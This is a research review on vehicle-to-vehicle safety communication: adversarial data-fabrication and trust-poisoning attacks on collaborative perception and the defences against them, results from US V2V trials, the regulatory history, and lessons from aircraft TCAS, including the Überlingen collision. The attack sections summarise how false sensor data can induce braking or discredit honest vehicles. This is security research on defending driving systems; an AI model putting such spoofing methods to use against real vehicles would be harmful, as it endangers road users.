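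An earlier defence relied on a majority vote among vehicles. An attacker can defeat it by sending the false data only to the victim, much as the treacherous commander in the Byzantine generals problem sends different orders to different lieutenants. The other vehicles never receive the false data, so they cannot vote against it.

### From a half-metre shift to hard braking

A fake car on an empty road conflicts with the data from every honest vehicle that can see that place. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* tests a smaller change, in which the attacker shifts the apparent position of a real car by up to half a metre. The victim is vulnerable even though its own sensors can detect that car, because its software merges the attacker's features with its own before it locates any objects.

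The attack can make a car in the next lane seem to drift towards the victim, so that the victim brakes unnecessarily. It can also make a vehicle blocking the victim's lane seem to be out of the way.

A small shift in a car's apparent position can matter because driving software uses past positions to predict future ones. If a car seems to move half a metre sideways in 0.3 seconds, its apparent sideways speed is about 1.7 metres per second. Software that projects this motion two seconds ahead would place the car 3.3 metres to the side, roughly the width of a lane.

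Zhang, Zhang and Mao first tested the attack on single frames, trying to shift a detected box by 0.5 to 2 metres. In 300 simulated cases, the attack moved the box close to the intended place 75 to 94 per cent of the time, depending on which of three neural networks merged the features. It succeeded in 76 per cent of 200 cases from V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles. It also worked when vehicles used different networks, succeeding in 87.5 per cent of cases for one such pairing.

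They then attacked three frames in a row, with shifts of at most half a metre, and passed the results to tracking and prediction software. The tracked position was wrong by about 1.4 metres, and the predicted path typically by 3 to 5 metres when the attacker had full knowledge of the prediction software. A case counted as dangerous if the two vehicles' predicted paths came within 3 metres of each other, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in 19 to 50 per cent of 102 simulated cases, depending on the fusion network and the attacker's knowledge, and in 7 to 11 per cent of 45 cases from real recordings.

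Those cases replayed recorded traffic, so the victim car could not respond. In a further simulation, the car drove itself. The attack caused needless braking on 9 of 12 clear roads and on average cut the car's speed by about half within a second. When the attacker tried to hide a stopped vehicle, the car braked late in 4 of 10 cases, and some of these ended in collisions at 12 to 14 km/h.

The attacker had an advantage in these runs because it was the only vehicle sharing data with the victim. It also searched for roads where the victim was likely to respond. The victim did not always brake when a run was repeated.

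Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested CAD and four other existing defences. LUCIA compares vehicles' features and gives less weight to those that differ. MADE leaves out one sender's features and looks for abnormal changes. MATE keeps a trust score for each sender, based on how well its detections match those of others over time. ROBOSAC tries different groups of senders until it finds one whose results agree. The researchers also built their own defence, PoseGuard, which compares features only around objects that could affect the car's path.

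The table shows the percentage of attacks that four of the defences each detected when set to raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest cases. At that setting, a defence that flagged cases at random would detect 5 per cent of attacks.

| Defence | Single frames, simulated, shifts of 0.5–2 m | Three frames, simulated, up to 0.5 m | Three frames, real recordings, up to 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD | 47–73% | 5–13% | 6–7% |
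| LUCIA | 7–10% | 5–9% | 4% |
| MADE | 8–9% | 7–8% | 6% |
| PoseGuard | 96–99% | 58–84% | 49–53% |

ROBOSAC and MATE detected at most 5 per cent of the single-frame attacks. LUCIA failed because it averages over a feature map of about 140,000 locations, and the attack alters only around 50 of them. PoseGuard avoids this problem by examining one object at a time. But it mainly detects the unusual strength of the attacker's features, so it caught only 9 to 15 per cent of attacks when a weaker version was used. That version still succeeded in 42 to 68 per cent of the simulated single-frame cases.

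Zhang, Zhang and Mao also considered having a car ignore outside data wherever its own sensors are good enough. False data then could not stop it from braking for a vehicle it can detect. They regard doing this reliably, without losing reports of hidden objects, as an open problem.

### Making an honest vehicle look like a liar

All these defences treat disagreement as a sign of dishonesty. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used that assumption to make an honest vehicle look dishonest. The attacker puts an object on the road that lidar registers as a car from the side but not from directly behind. The attacker sends no messages and needs no credentials.

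An honest vehicle following the object detects nothing, while vehicles to the side detect a car. Each accurately reports what its software found. The defence treats the vehicle in the minority as the source of the disagreement and reduces its influence or discards its data. Signatures don't help because every message is genuine.

Liu and colleagues simulated the attack in 430 scenes of ten frames each, with two to five connected vehicles. They also inserted the objects into recordings from V2X-Real. For each defence, the table gives the combination of object and detection software that produced the highest rate of wrongful blame. TrustReflect is their proposed countermeasure.

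| Defence and data | Honest vehicle flagged, no attack | With attack | With attack and TrustReflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, simulated | 13% | 88% | 29% |
| MADE, simulated | 10% | 52% | 9% |
| LUCIA, simulated | 37% | 57% | 10% |
| CAD, simulated | not reported | 51% | 1% |
| MATE, real recordings | 28% | 55% | 25% |
| MADE, real recordings | 9% | 44% | 10% |
| LUCIA, real recordings | 30% | 40% | 8% |

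The percentages are not directly comparable between defences because MATE's result covers all ten frames, while the others are for single frames. For CAD, an attack counted as successful if it produced a conflict at the object's location. The column without an attack matters as much as the headline result of 88 per cent, because LUCIA gave an honest vehicle almost no weight in more than a third of simulated frames when nobody was attacking. The attack therefore added only 20 percentage points.

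Wrongly excluding a vehicle worsens the remaining vehicles' perception. Average precision fell by up to 6 percentage points across all simulated scenes, and by up to 13 in scenes chosen to favour the attacker. The loss is greatest when the excluded vehicle has a view that no other vehicle has. None of the tested defences excluded a vehicle permanently, but an honest vehicle could lose its credentials if such alarms led to revocation.

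The evidence from physical tests is more limited. Liu and colleagues used a real lidar to scan two full-size prototypes on a closed road, with the lidar and prototypes stationary. As intended, detection software found a car from the side but missed it from behind. The test confirmed the difference between the two views, but it did not show that the attack works against a defence running on moving vehicles.

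### Catching liars without excluding honest senders

Liu and colleagues call the problem a sensitivity–attribution dilemma. A defence that reacts to a disagreement about one object can catch a subtle lie, but it can also be led to blame an honest vehicle. For example, a check might add up disagreement on a single scale and flag any sender above a threshold. A lie that shifts a car by half a metre creates a small disagreement, while an honest vehicle's failure to detect a car creates a large one. A threshold low enough to catch the lie would therefore also flag the honest vehicle.

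The results for ROBOSAC fit this account. ROBOSAC evaluates the whole scene at once, so a disagreement about one object rarely led it to exclude an honest vehicle. For the same reason, it missed nearly all the small shifts in Zhang, Zhang and Mao's tests. LUCIA became harder to fool when it averaged features over larger areas, but this also removed the fine detail it needs to detect false data.

However, a defence that is less sensitive to lies is not necessarily fairer. MATE and MADE missed most small shifts in a car's reported position and still often blamed the honest vehicle. MATE treats overlapping boxes as a match, so it accepts a car in slightly the wrong place but counts a missing car against the sender, even when the disagreement is honest. Other designs could do better at both catching lies and tolerating honest disagreement.

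Even without an attack on trust, most flagged vehicles can be honest, because liars are probably rare. Suppose one vehicle in 1,000 lies, and a check catches 80 per cent of liars but also flags 5 per cent of honest vehicles. It would flag about 62 honest vehicles for every liar it caught. If the authority waited for three independent alarms about a vehicle before revoking it, about 80 per cent of revoked vehicles would be liars. But a broken sensor produces the same error repeatedly, and an attacker can keep its object in front of the same victim, so three alarms may have a single cause.

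Liu and colleagues address the dilemma with TrustReflect, which lets vehicles report uncertainty. Each vehicle checks its own observations for the kind of conflict that would make others distrust it, and marks the disputed area as uncertain. Other vehicles then leave that area out when they calculate that vehicle's trust score. TrustReflect greatly reduced wrongful blame in every defence, although MATE still penalised the honest vehicle in 29 per cent of simulated cases, compared with about 10 per cent when TrustReflect ran without an attack.

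A lying vehicle gains little by marking a fabricated object as uncertain, since receivers then ignore the object too. But it could leave out a real hazard, mark the area as uncertain and avoid any penalty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TrustReflect cannot distinguish honest uncertainty from deliberate omission. In their tests, a vehicle began to mark an area as uncertain after disagreeing with the majority for two frames in a row, so the only vehicle to detect a real obstacle might withdraw a true report. The published results measure wrongful blame and detection accuracy, but not how many liars the defences would still catch with TrustReflect in use.

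*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* proposes judging each object separately, which could make this attack easier. The method caps trust, so one object that looks different from behind might be enough to discredit an honest vehicle. PoseGuard closely compares features around each object and could be vulnerable in the same way, but none of these studies tested this attack against either method.

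Another option is to decide how to drive separately from which vehicles to trust. A car that receives conflicting reports can slow down for the disputed place without excluding any vehicle. This would be the right response in the trust-poisoning attack, since there really is an object on the road. The authority could then revoke credentials only after disagreements at several places, on different days and with different witnesses. An attacker would find it hard to follow one victim for that long, but a vehicle that really was sending false data would also stay in the system longer.

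### What these tests leave unknown about real roads

The success rates apply only once an attacker is in place with a suitable victim nearby. They do not measure how often anyone would attempt an attack, which depends on motive, cost and the chance of being caught. Researchers have to make assumptions about these in a simulation. Ship and aircraft operators already have to deal with false positions, but no study described here measured attacks in ordinary road traffic.

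Most of the attackers also knew a great deal about the systems they attacked. Zhang, Zhang and Mao gave their attacker the details of the neural network that detects objects, and Liu and colleagues' attacker knew the defence and its thresholds as well. Both teams tested academic software, and commercial systems may have undisclosed defences or unpublished weaknesses.

Recorded data can show that a false report changes what a car detects, but not how the car or the driver behind it would react. The same limitation applies to honest reports. Simulations let vehicles react, but the results depend on the rules researchers give the vehicles. Needless braking is harmless on an empty simulated road but could cause a rear-end collision in dense traffic.

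Defences may also perform worse outside the data used to tune them. CAD detected 47 to 73 per cent of the larger shifts in simulation but only about 22 per cent in real recordings, where its maps of free and occupied ground were less reliable. Even a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would produce a false alarm every two seconds on average if a car checked one object ten times a second.

Trials with moving vehicles and working radios on a closed track could answer some of these questions, including whether a defence reacts quickly enough and how often it wrongly flags a vehicle as sending false data over months of normal driving. Researchers cannot responsibly answer them by attacking cars in live traffic.

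## What trials and deployments on public roads have found

Between 2012 and 2021, US agencies put V2V radios into thousands of vehicles that people drove to work, on errands and on city business. These trials could measure how often drivers get unnecessary warnings in everyday traffic, and whether drivers who receive a warning behave differently from those who don't.

The first large trial, the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, began in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in August 2012 and ran for a year with about 2,800 vehicles. For six months each, 127 people drove cars with built-in V2V, and another 293 had aftermarket devices in their own cars for twelve months. Most of the other vehicles, about 2,390, had devices that only transmitted. Their drivers received no warnings, but the other cars could detect these vehicles.

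The Tampa Hillsborough Expressway Authority ran a later trial in Florida, from March 2019 to June 2020, with just over 800 vehicles. Most belonged to commuters who used the same expressway. The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation (USDOT), evaluated both trials independently.

### How often the warnings were right

In Ann Arbor, drivers of cars with built-in V2V received 2,454 alerts of the most urgent kind. Nodine, Stevens and colleagues checked these alerts against video of the ten seconds before each one and the five seconds after (*Independent Evaluation of Light-Vehicle Safety Applications Based on Vehicle-to-Vehicle Communications*, 2015). They mainly judged whether the other vehicle was where it could pose the kind of threat the warning covers, so an alert could be valid even if a crash was not close.

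Lam, Chupp and colleagues (2022) did a similar analysis for Tampa in *Safety Impact Assessment of THEA Connected Vehicle Pilot Safety Applications*, using the vehicles' recorded messages. The table gives the share of alerts counted as correctly located in each evaluation.

| Warning | Ann Arbor | Tampa |
|---|---|---|
| Forward collision | 33% of 1,115 | 33% of 259 |
| Intersection movement assist | 39% of 895, then 94% of 126 after a software change | 21% of 133 |
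| Blind spot and lane change | 54% of 242 | Not installed |
| Emergency electronic brake light | Too few to analyse | 94% of 16 |
| Car turning right in front of a streetcar | Not installed | 20% of 45 |

In both cities, two-thirds of forward-collision alerts were false, usually because the other vehicle was in a different lane. In Ann Arbor, only 10 per cent of alerts about stopped vehicles were valid, compared with 41 per cent for moving ones. Nodine and colleagues suggest this is because the stopped vehicles were farther away when the alerts were issued, and the system was worse at working out the lane at that distance. If a car's estimate of its own heading is wrong by one degree, a vehicle 100 metres ahead seems to be 1.7 metres to one side of its true position, about half the width of a lane.

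The receiving car's software also affected the share of alerts that were valid. That share was more than twice as high for one carmaker's forward-collision system as for any other carmaker's. Results varied little with the type of device in the other vehicle. Of two aftermarket suppliers, 49 per cent of one's alerts were valid, while 58 per cent of the other's were for vehicles on the opposite side of the road.

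In the first six months of the Ann Arbor trial, 61 per cent of intersection warnings were false, many of them triggered by vehicles on ramps and overpasses. After the carmakers changed the software, this fell to 6 per cent. Another 22 per cent occurred at real intersections where there was no threat, for example when a driver was turning right and the other car was approaching from the right. The remaining 72 per cent pointed to a possible conflict.

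The change also reduced alerts at real intersections. The total fell from 349 to 119, and the rate per mile fell by about half. Before the change, cars starting from a stop had received alerts about vehicles more than 140 metres away. Afterward, the farthest was less than 45 metres away. Some of the lost alerts may have been useful early warnings.

Tampa's devices had the same problem with bridges six years later. Vehicles passing over or under the driver's road triggered 68 of the 133 intersection alerts that the evaluators could check. The elevation in each message could have ruled out many of these vehicles. Lam and colleagues recommended accounting for differences in elevation and heading.

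The evaluators found few missed alerts in Ann Arbor: none for forward collisions, 11 possible cases for cars pulling out at intersections, and one for lane changes, which a satellite-positioning error had caused. But they searched mainly for situations that resembled those in which alerts had sounded, and they did not know the carmakers' rules for issuing alerts. They therefore could not establish that the systems detected every danger, even among equipped vehicles.

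The trials produced the least evidence on the warnings for which V2V seemed most valuable. Harding and colleagues thought no onboard sensor could replicate the intersection warning, left turn assist or emergency electronic brake light, but only the intersection warning produced enough alerts in Ann Arbor to analyse. Few cars there had left turn assist, and the hard braking that triggers emergency electronic brake light is rare in city traffic. In Tampa, 15 of 16 brake-light alerts were valid, but in 11 of them the braking vehicle was in an adjacent lane.

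### What false alerts did to drivers

False alerts seldom caused visible trouble. Among 2,384 alerts in Ann Arbor, Nodine and colleagues found 13 false alerts that startled, irritated or distracted the driver or led to an unnecessary reaction. Eight drivers braked for a false forward-collision alert, decelerating at up to 2.7 m/s². Only one had a vehicle behind, and that vehicle was already changing lanes.

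Drivers ignored almost all of the roughly 750 false forward-collision alerts, which is reassuring for a system that only warns. But cars that braked automatically on every alert would have braked needlessly each time. The results support NHTSA's doubts about using satellite positioning to control the vehicle, and suggest that even warnings needed better positioning or software.

More than half of the drivers rated each warning as desirable once the intersection software had improved, although they were more neutral about the system as a whole. Eighteen per cent found the warnings distracting. Drivers often named false alerts as a major problem, but those whose warnings were more often false were not significantly less likely to want the technology in their own cars. Privacy was a larger obstacle, as more than half said they would not use V2V if it shared their location and travel patterns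 with businesses, the government and other organisations.

Drivers in New York had similar complaints. The city's trial put V2V into about 3,000 municipal vehicles and collected data from January to November 2021. According to USDOT's *NYC Connected Vehicle Pilot Found That 83 Percent of Participants Felt Safer* (2022), 38 per cent of surveyed drivers thought the alerts helped them drive more safely. About 46 per cent worried about too many alerts, 45 per cent about distraction and 40 per cent about false alerts. The 83 per cent in the title refers to 24 visually impaired pedestrians who tested a phone app for crossing the street.

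### Positioning and radio reception

Tall buildings in New York repeatedly weakened or blocked satellite signals. USDOT's *Piloting Connected Vehicle Technology in New York City's Dense Urban Setting* (2025) describes how the city's team added distance measurements from roadside radios to correct the vehicles' positions. To test the correction, the team fixed laser pointers to a few vehicles and marked with chalk where the beams hit the road, so that drivers could return to exactly the same place on each lap and the team could compare the reported positions.

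The technical standard required a vehicle to stop transmitting when it lost its satellite fix. USDOT's *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program (2024 Update)* (2024) calls this rule impractical in a dense city. The rule would also make a missing signal even less reliable as a sign that a road is clear, because an equipped car could disappear from other cars' displays at intersections where buildings also hide it from view.

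Trials also had problems with radio signals. Another trial, in Wyoming, equipped about 325 trucks and official vehicles. Trailers blocked the signals from antennas on the cab roofs until engineers moved the antennas to the side mirrors. In Tampa, a local amateur radio operator's transmissions made the V2V radios treat their channel as busy, which slowed data uploads by up to half.

Reception can be good under easier conditions. USDOT's *Cooperative Intelligent Transport System Pilot in Finland* (2025) reports that 90 to 98 per cent of safety messages arrived when vehicles and roadside units sent ten a second, with delays below 100 milliseconds. These tests took place in controlled scenarios on a 1.7-kilometre track in Sodankylä, so they provide little evidence about reception when signals are blocked at city corners or hundreds of vehicles crowd the channel.

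Most of the false alerts in Ann Arbor and Tampa occurred because the receiving computer misidentified the other vehicle's lane, level or direction after its message had arrived, so even perfect reception would not have prevented them.

### Whether warnings changed how people drove

A driver who brakes after an alert might have braked anyway. To account for this, the Tampa trial made some alerts silent, meaning the car's computer logged the warning without showing it to the driver. Comparing what drivers did after silent and active alerts in similar situations shows the effect of the warning itself.

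The 16-month trial produced 8,073 alerts, but only 508 came from V2V. The rest relied on roadside equipment, and most of those were wrong-way warnings at a single expressway entrance. About 500 of the vehicles never had an alert. On average, a vehicle was in radio contact with other equipped vehicles for 87 minutes during the trial, or about five minutes a month. To make encounters more likely, the organisers had recruited people who drove the same route, but the pandemic cut traffic sharply from March 2020.

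After removing false alerts and those without a real hazard, Lam and colleagues had 40 silent and 38 active forward-collision alerts. They grouped these by speed, following distance and closing speed, and 12 groups contained both kinds. The table compares the averages.

| Driver's response | Silent alert | Active alert |
|---|---|---|
| Time from alert to braking | 1.2 s | 1.1 s |
| Average deceleration over five seconds | 0.8 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |
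| Peak deceleration | 1.4 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Time to collision when braking began | 4.3 s | 4.6 s |

None of the differences was statistically significant, so the evaluators treated the warning as having no effect on the chance of a crash, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect. Based on the published averages and variances, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference in peak deceleration runs from about 0.6 m/s² weaker with an active alert to about 0.8 m/s² stronger.

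Forward-collision warnings are also a weak test of V2V, because the driver can usually see the vehicle ahead. Messages should matter more when the driver can't see the danger, but there were only 13 hazardous brake-light alerts and 28 hazardous intersection alerts in Tampa. For most of these, the evaluators could not match silent and active cases or had no record of braking, so they drew no conclusion about either type of warning.

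New York's results were more favourable. Based on a statistical analysis of recorded events, USDOT reports that intersection movement assist reduced the risk of a conflict (a situation that might lead to a crash) between the two vehicles. The trial compared drivers with and without active warnings, and conditions before and after the warnings were switched on. This is the best evidence from these trials that a V2V warning can change what happens at an intersection, although most conflicts don't lead to a crash.

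Other favourable figures should be read with more caution. USDOT credits New York's lane-change warning with cutting unsafe lane changes by 46 per cent, but doesn't explain how it reached that figure. In the earlier New York summary, the benefits reported for that warning come from a traffic simulation. In Wyoming, drivers slowed within three seconds of 85 per cent of forward-collision warnings, but that figure alone doesn't show how often they would have slowed without a warning. In Tampa, drivers often braked after alerts they never saw.

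In New York, drivers also responded to speed warnings from roadside equipment, slowing to the limit in 47 more of every 1,000 recorded events than when the system was in silent mode. This shows that some drivers respond to messages, but a speed warning doesn't depend on another vehicle's report.

### From warnings to prevented crashes

None of the cars with forward-collision warning in Ann Arbor had a rear-end crash, so the trial could not measure whether the warnings reduced such crashes. The 127 drivers of cars with built-in V2V together drove roughly 740,000 miles (1.2 million kilometres). At average US rates, vehicles covering that distance would be in about two police-reported crashes, including kinds that V2V does not address.

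Official estimates of lives saved therefore came from models. Harding and colleagues calculated that intersection and left-turn warnings could prevent 25,000 to 592,000 crashes and save 49 to 1,083 lives a year once the whole US fleet had V2V. The often-quoted figure of 81 per cent was not measured either. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle (V2V) Communications for Safety* gives it as the share of light-vehicle crashes by unimpaired drivers that the research aimed to "reduce, mitigate, or prevent".

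The Volpe Center's method estimates the effectiveness of a warning, E, as

E = 1 − (M₁/M₀) × (C₁/C₀)

Here M is how often drivers get into a particular kind of dangerous situation, and C is the chance that the situation ends in a crash. Subscript 1 means with warnings and 0 means without. If warnings leave M unchanged but halve C, E is 50 per cent. In Tampa, the evaluators set C₁/C₀ to 1 for forward-collision warnings because drivers' responses did not differ measurably.

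For the national estimates, researchers calculated the chance of a crash using computer simulations based on past crash records, data from the Ann Arbor trial and experiments in driving simulators. Driving simulators can reproduce emergencies that rarely occur in a trial, but their drivers face no physical danger and have not spent months hearing alerts that are mostly false. If people respond less on real roads, the benefit will be smaller than estimated.

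Estimates of how many crashes V2V would prevent multiply assumptions about how many vehicles have radios and how often warnings work. Suppose a million crashes a year are of a type that V2V covers. If every vehicle has a radio and warnings prevent half of these crashes, V2V prevents 500,000. If half the vehicles have radios, both vehicles have one in only a quarter of encounters. If warnings also prevent only a quarter of the crashes in those encounters, the total falls to 62,500. Such differences help explain how one official estimate could range from 25,000 to 592,000.

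The trials support some steps in these models. Vehicles from different manufacturers exchanged usable messages, and some warnings identified real conflicts. There is much weaker evidence that correct warnings prevent crashes. The modelled savings could still be right for hidden hazards, because the trials produced too few hidden hazards to test those estimates.

### Why adoption stalled

USDOT treated the Ann Arbor trial as a reason to proceed with V2V. The Volpe Center's *Safety Pilot Model Deployment*, which reviews lessons from the trial, calls the wider programme "a major success" that led to the proposal to require V2V in new cars.

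NHTSA wanted a requirement to solve the problem that V2V offered little value to early buyers. The trial avoided this problem because the organisers supplied the equipment, paid participants $200 each and filled the area with transmitting vehicles, help that a private buyer would not have had. The US research programme had listed making V2V useful to the first vehicles equipped with it among its goals.

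Competing radio standards made the problem worse. DSRC radios cannot exchange messages directly with radios that use its cellular successor, C-V2X. If every car had a radio and half used each standard, only half of all pairs of cars could communicate. NHTSA's proposal would have allowed other technologies only if they could work with DSRC.

The two systems also depended on spectrum that regulators wanted for other uses. In November 2020, the FCC gave 45 megahertz of the V2V band to unlicensed uses such as Wi-Fi and left 30 for transport using C-V2X. The New York trial was still using DSRC. Its final report, *Connected Vehicle Pilot Deployment Program Phase 3* (Talas, Opie and colleagues, 2021), acknowledged that DSRC would no longer be the basis for connected vehicles. Wyoming began a further phase of its trial to replace its DSRC devices. Carmakers that had waited to see which standard would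 win avoided a similar expense.

NHTSA withdrew its proposal in November 2023, citing the arrival of new communication technology and the change to the radio band (Federal Register, 2023). The agency still thought V2V had "tremendous promise", but wanted significant further analysis before deciding whether to set a standard. Most organisations that commented on the proposal supported a requirement, while most individual citizens who commented raised concerns about cybersecurity, privacy or sensitivity to radio waves.

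The withdrawal therefore did not mean that V2V had failed on the road. But the trials had not produced evidence that might have overcome the delay, such as a measured fall in crashes or a clear benefit to the first buyers.

### Where V2V stands in late 2026

In the United States, carmakers can use C-V2X, which the FCC first permitted by waiver in April 2023, but no federal rule requires them to install it. The last DSRC licences are about to expire, and vehicles and roadside units from the early trials would need new radios.

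Most European deployments have used ITS-G5, a relative of DSRC, though some increasingly use C-V2X, according to USDOT. In 2019, EU member states rejected rules that would have favoured ITS-G5. That year Volkswagen launched a Golf, an ordinary family car, with ITS-G5 as standard equipment, even though no law required V2V. China settled on C-V2X early and reserved part of the 5.9-gigahertz band for it in 2018, so its carmakers did not have to choose between standards.

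India has proposed the broadest requirement. On 3 August 2026, its transport ministry published a draft rule based on AIS-230, a new technical standard for V2V equipment, which Sahoo (2026) describes in *Centre Proposes Mandatory V2V Safety Tech for All New Vehicles*. *India's V2V Vehicle Safety System Proposal Explained* (2026) reports that the standard would apply from October 2027 and that all new vehicles in the main road categories would need V2V from October 2028. News coverage up to late October 2026 reported no final rule.

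The draft specifies C-V2X, so India would avoid a split between standards. It covers two-wheelers as well as cars and commercial vehicles, according to Autocar India's *MoRTH proposes mandatory V2V communication systems from October 2028*. That would extend state sharing to motorcyclists, whom other drivers can easily overlook. But a small motorcycle has less room than a car for equipment and a display, and its rider may find it harder to notice a warning.

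Even a firm requirement to fit V2V in new vehicles would take years to have much effect. If new vehicles made up 7 per cent of those on the road each year, about 35 per cent would have V2V after five years, and both vehicles would have it in only about 12 per cent of encounters.

### Driverless cars that manage without V2V

While V2V was stalling, driverless taxis began carrying passengers without it. Waymo's cars rely instead on onboard sensors, detailed maps and cautious driving. By September 2025, they had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company calculated that they had about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

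An earlier analysis by Waymo's researchers is more relevant to V2V because it separated crashes by type. Over 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025, the cars had 96 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark. Officials had estimated that V2V would prevent the most crashes at intersections.

This is strong evidence that a car without V2V can drive much more safely than the average person. The comparison was with human drivers, not with similar driverless cars that had radios, so it doesn't measure what V2V would add to such a car. The company also did its own analysis and chose where its cars operated. For people who drive their own cars, a warning radio might still be a cheaper way to avoid some of these crashes than a full set of sensors and a driving computer.

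The fleet's dependence on communication caused delays on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. According to the company, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service.

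The cars' own sensors could detect that the traffic signals were dark. The delay came from a check that worked for isolated requests but became a bottleneck when one event affected many cars at once. V2V could have done little to settle who should go first, because few vehicles in the surrounding traffic had radios.

In response, Waymo planned to send its whole fleet information about power cuts so that cars could cross dark intersections more decisively. The rule for unverified reports would forbid using a shared report to reduce caution in this way. Doing so is easier to justify here than at a blind crossing, because each car can check with its own cameras that the signal is dark and must still watch for traffic before it moves.

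## What the record of aircraft and ships shows

Since 1993, US airliners have had to carry a system that queries nearby aircraft, and large ships have broadcast their positions since the early 2000s. This record is much longer than that of the road trials. It includes fatal collisions that investigators reconstructed second by second, so it can show how a warning system fails in an emergency.

### What each system measures and what it takes on trust

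The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends a radio query to nearby aircraft, and a radio on each aircraft, called a transponder, replies automatically. TCAS calculates the distance from the delay. If the other aircraft is 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) away, the signal takes 62 microseconds to travel there and back, and the transponder adds a known processing time. A directional antenna also gives a rough bearing. TCAS cannot measure the other aircraft's height, so it relies on the altitude in the reply.

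TCAS estimates the time to a collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed. Two aircraft 7 nautical miles apart and closing at 700 knots would meet in 36 seconds. TCAS II, the version on airliners, can issue two kinds of alert as the danger grows. Caleb Wagner of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described them in a presentation on the 2025 Washington accident (Wagner (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*). A traffic advisory tells pilots to look for the other aircraft but not to manoeuvre on the advisory alone. A resolution advisory tells them to climb or descend, and they learn to obey it immediately. If both aircraft have TCAS II, the two computers coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

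Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B) works more like V2V. An aircraft finds its own position by satellite navigation and broadcasts it at least once a second. Since 2020, the United States has required aircraft in most controlled airspace to send these broadcasts (ADS-B Out), but it doesn't require them to receive broadcasts from others (ADS-B In), so many aircraft transmit data that others nearby cannot receive.

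Ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position, course and speed every few seconds while they are moving. AIS signals can sometimes reach a ship behind a headland that blocks radar. International rules require AIS on passenger ships and on other ships of 300 gross tonnage or more that sail internationally, but many fishing boats and yachts don't carry it.

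| System | What the receiver measures | What it takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Distance and approximate bearing | Height and identity |
| ADS-B | Nothing, unless it also has TCAS or radar | Position, height, speed and identity |
| AIS | Nothing, unless its radar can detect the ship | Position, course, speed and identity |

### How much TCAS reduces the risk

Mid-air collisions are too rare for researchers to measure the benefit of TCAS by counting them. They simulate close encounters instead. Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, used a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data, which covered more than 24 million flight hours and 393,077 encounters. They generated 500,000 realistic encounters and ran them with different equipment and pilot responses. Their measure was the risk ratio:

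risk ratio = (chance of a near collision with TCAS) / (chance without TCAS)

A near collision usually means that two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The table gives the results for version 7.1, the update being tested.

| Situation | Risk ratio | Reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both aircraft have TCAS and both crews comply | 1.59% | 63-fold |
| Both have TCAS but one crew does not respond | 9.61% | 10-fold |
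| Only one aircraft has TCAS | 12.29% | 8-fold |

The last row helps explain why TCAS offered early buyers more than V2V does. An airline that installed it gained protection against collisions with every aircraft that had an ordinary transponder, which air traffic control already used. In the middle row, where one crew ignores its instruction, the remaining risk is six times as high as when both comply, and almost as high as if the other aircraft had no TCAS.

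In the US data, aircraft had such an encounter about once every 61 flight hours. Without TCAS, 0.3 per cent of these would have become near collisions, or about one every 20,000 flight hours. With TCAS in both aircraft and full compliance, the rate falls to about one every 1.3 million flight hours.

Estimates for Europe are less favourable. *Airborne collision avoidance system*, an overview of European requirements, puts the reduction in collision risk there at a factor of about five. Espindle and colleagues found that aircraft in European encounters were more often climbing or descending, which makes their future height harder for TCAS to predict. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) examined two faults in version 7.0. The software sometimes failed to reverse advice that had stopped working, and pilots told to "adjust vertical speed" often adjusted it in the wrong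 direction. Together, these faults implied one collision every three years in European airspace. Version 7.1 addressed both faults and replaced the confusing instruction with "level off".

### Überlingen: two instructions that each would have worked

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were on crossing paths over southern Germany. Both were at 36,000 feet and had working TCAS. They collided near Überlingen, killing everyone on both aircraft.

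Germany's air accident investigation bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the events from flight recorders, TCAS data and radar (BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004)).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in both aircraft |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend and the Tupolev to climb; both crews begin to descend |
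| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

A pilot in the Tupolev's cockpit who had no duties on that flight twice pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb. The captain answered that the controller was guiding them down.

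Simulations by EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, confirmed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. Moving in opposite directions at the specified 1,500 feet a minute, they would have been about 1,500 feet apart after 30 seconds. The BFU also concluded that without TCAS, the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision, because the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev descended. The danger came from one crew following the controller while the other followed TCAS.

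The rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but it also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. International rules left the decision to the pilot. The BFU recommended that pilots follow a TCAS instruction even if a controller contradicts it, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

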